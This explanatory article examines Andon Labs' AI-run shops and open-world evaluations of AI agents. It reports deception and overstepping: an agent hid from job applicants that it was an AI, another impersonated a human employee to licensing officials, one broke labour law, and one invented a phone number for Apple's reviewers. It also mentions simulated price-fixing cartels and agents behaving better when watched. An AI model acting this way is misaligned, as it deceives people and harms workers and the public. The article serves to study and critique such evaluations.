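People in these tests can lose time, money or a job, so they need protection. Andon Labs formally employs the store's workers, guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protection. Blooloop quotes the company's warning that such guarantees will become "intractable" as people become less involved in decisions.

Guaranteed pay limits the harm but doesn't prevent all of it. Newsbeast reports that Mona sends messages late at night and has mishandled requests for leave. According to etailment, Andon Labs has had to step in several times at the store because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the employees watched out for it themselves. These interventions are necessary, and the evaluation should report each one as a result.

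Job applicants had less protection than employees. Luna interviewed them by phone or video call and didn't always tell them it was an AI. It argued that saying so in a job listing would confuse people and put off good applicants. This commercial concern is a poor reason to take away someone's chance to refuse. Telling every applicant in advance might change who applies, but the evaluator can report the disclosure as a condition of the test. Officials and suppliers don't volunteer for these experiments either. When Mona applied for an alcohol licence, it impersonated an Andon Labs employee because it thought officials would give a human priority.

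The guarantees also limit what the store can show about AI employers in general. Andon Labs reviews serious decisions and pays people regardless of what Luna decides. Staff who know this may speak more freely or worry less about breaking Luna's rules. At a company where nobody reviewed the agent's decisions, staff might obey the same agent more, and it might do more damage.

### The dismissal reported in August 2026

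On 14 August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Many headlines presented this as an AI firing a human. The sequence of events gives Luna a smaller part:

1. Luna wrote an attendance policy after the store opened and later lost track of it.
2. It gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but went no further.
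3. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own policies and to assess whether the employee was still a good fit.
4. Luna recommended parting ways.
5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The third step is a strong intervention because it directed Luna where to look and suggested what to decide. The case therefore shows that Luna would recommend dismissal when someone pointed it to the policy and asked about this employee, but not that it would have acted on its own. The months of delay suggest it wouldn't have. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, also thought that the humans seemed to have led Luna to the decision.

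Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. That is believable, but Andon Labs had no human manager in the same position. It replayed the case with seven leading models, which makes them easier to compare because each can receive the same information. Giving that information to a few dozen experienced shop managers would provide a human baseline.

Luna was lenient on other occasions too. In July, an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the store 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded no issue. Luna was then running on Fable 5, which had formed price-fixing cartels in Andon Labs' simulations. One incident is little evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that is ruthless towards simulated competitors will also be ruthless towards real staff.

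Petersson expects this to change as companies train models to pursue goals more ruthlessly. He has also said that more ruthless models made more money in tests. If so, ranking models by a store's profit alone will favour the ones that treat people worst. Evaluators can reduce this by reporting late wages, refused leave, breaches of labour law and complaints alongside profit.

News reports and databases also misreported the case. World Journal's *AI管理商店 最後人類員工也被炒了* reported that the store had fired its last human employee, but SFGATE's September article describes a clerk in the store who told its reporter to order from Luna by phone. *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states that the dismissal led to financial losses. But the store was already losing money in the spring, and if attendance affected sales at all,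 the late openings are more likely to have reduced revenue than the end of them. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and anyone who counts incidents from such a database should check the original account.

### The case for open-world evaluations

These businesses fail most of the usual requirements for a controlled experiment. Kapoor and colleagues argue that such tests are still worth running. Their group of 17 researchers, called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), uses the term "open-world evaluation" for tests that broadly fit five criteria:

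- The agent works in a real setting.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There are only one or a few tasks.
- People may help when the agent meets an obstacle.
- The evaluators mainly study what the agent did, step by step, instead of calculating an average score.

Kapoor and colleagues include Project Vend and Andon Market among their examples, though most of the others involve software. They point out that a benchmark can overstate an agent's ability if developers optimise for it, but can also understate it if the agent fails because of an incidental obstacle, such as a website test meant to block automated programs. Running a benchmark's many tasks also leaves little money for each attempt. A single attempt with a large budget, and with help over incidental obstacles, better shows the most an agent can do. Kapoor and colleagues expect that what is possible today at great expense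 may soon be common, so they see such results as early warnings.

In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted the app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. The researchers attribute four of these interventions to Apple's rules or their own setup, and one to the agent, which couldn't find login details they had already given it. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which the researchers discovered only when they checked the logs later.

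The experiment cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. Nearly all the rest was spent on checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A similar change might help the café, where running the model sometimes costs more than the day's sales. An evaluator should measure how much of that cost comes from making decisions and how much from waking the agent when it has nothing to do.

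Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the method. Such tests are too few to rank models and may need an expert to judge the result. A log can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, more than anyone can read, so reviewers may miss important events. Test conditions also change over time, for example when solutions to a task appear on the internet. A shop has the same problem, because customers can read in the news how others tricked the agent.

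The group told its agent that it was being tested and argued that a success counts whether or not the agent knows this. The argument is more convincing for publishing an app, which is either in the store or not, than for managing staff, whom an agent may treat better when it knows it is being watched. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this concern is greatest for tests of how a model chooses to behave.

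They also give advice on reporting, which would help with most of the disputes about the shops:

| Advice | What it would mean for a shop |
|---|---|
| Say exactly what the test measures | Decide whether the aim is to open a shop, make a profit or manage people well |
| Try out the setup first | Place test orders, and check that staff can take payment when the agent is offline |
| Document human help | Record each rescue, reminder and ignored instruction, and the reason for it |
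| Watch the agent as it works | Catch an invented account number before customers pay into it |
| Measure cost | Separate set-up, rent, wages, stock, AI and the evaluators' own time |
| Study and release the logs | Let outsiders check the account, after removing customers' and employees' private details |

Mona and Luna both opened working businesses with hired staff, which is strong evidence that these models can open a business with human support. Both businesses then lost money, so neither shows that an agent can run one profitably.

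### Research, marketing or both

Critics doubt that the shops are research. Barmann writes that Andon Market has no clear purpose except to market the company behind it. SFGATE's reporter, who struggled to buy a root beer from Luna over the phone, objected that the experiment wasn't set up to give proper results.

Andon Labs has a product to sell, and every article about Luna is free advertising for it. In September 2026 the company opened a waiting list for Pion, the software it uses to run its own businesses, so that others can have agents run their companies. *Andon Labs*, Y Combinator's profile of the company, describes the company's aim as autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop".

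Andon Labs replies that AI-run businesses are coming anyway, and that it would rather go first, monitoring every interaction, than leave this to others. Axel Backlund told Observer that there is too little measurement of AI, and that reporting only the failures hides how capable the agents are. Petersson wants the public to think about AI employers while people can still influence the outcome, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. He points out that Anthropic's written principles for Claude don't cover AIs that employ people. Andon Labs also presents Pion as a way to run many more experiments than it could alone.

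Andon Labs's commercial motive doesn't make its results false, and a company that only wanted to advertise its software would be unlikely to choose a café with ten sales a day. Selection bias is more likely. Andon Labs chooses which episodes to describe, and amusing or alarming ones, such as the story about 3,000 rubber gloves, spread further than an ordinary week of correct orders. Its willingness to publish failures therefore doesn't prove that it is neutral. Readers learn that certain mistakes happen but not how often.

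Andon Labs could answer much of the criticism by saying in advance what it will measure, publishing full accounts for each shop and letting outsiders examine the logs. If other organisations start using Pion, there will be far more businesses to compare, but owners may not report the ones that fail. Andon Labs would need to count every business that starts, including those that close after a month.
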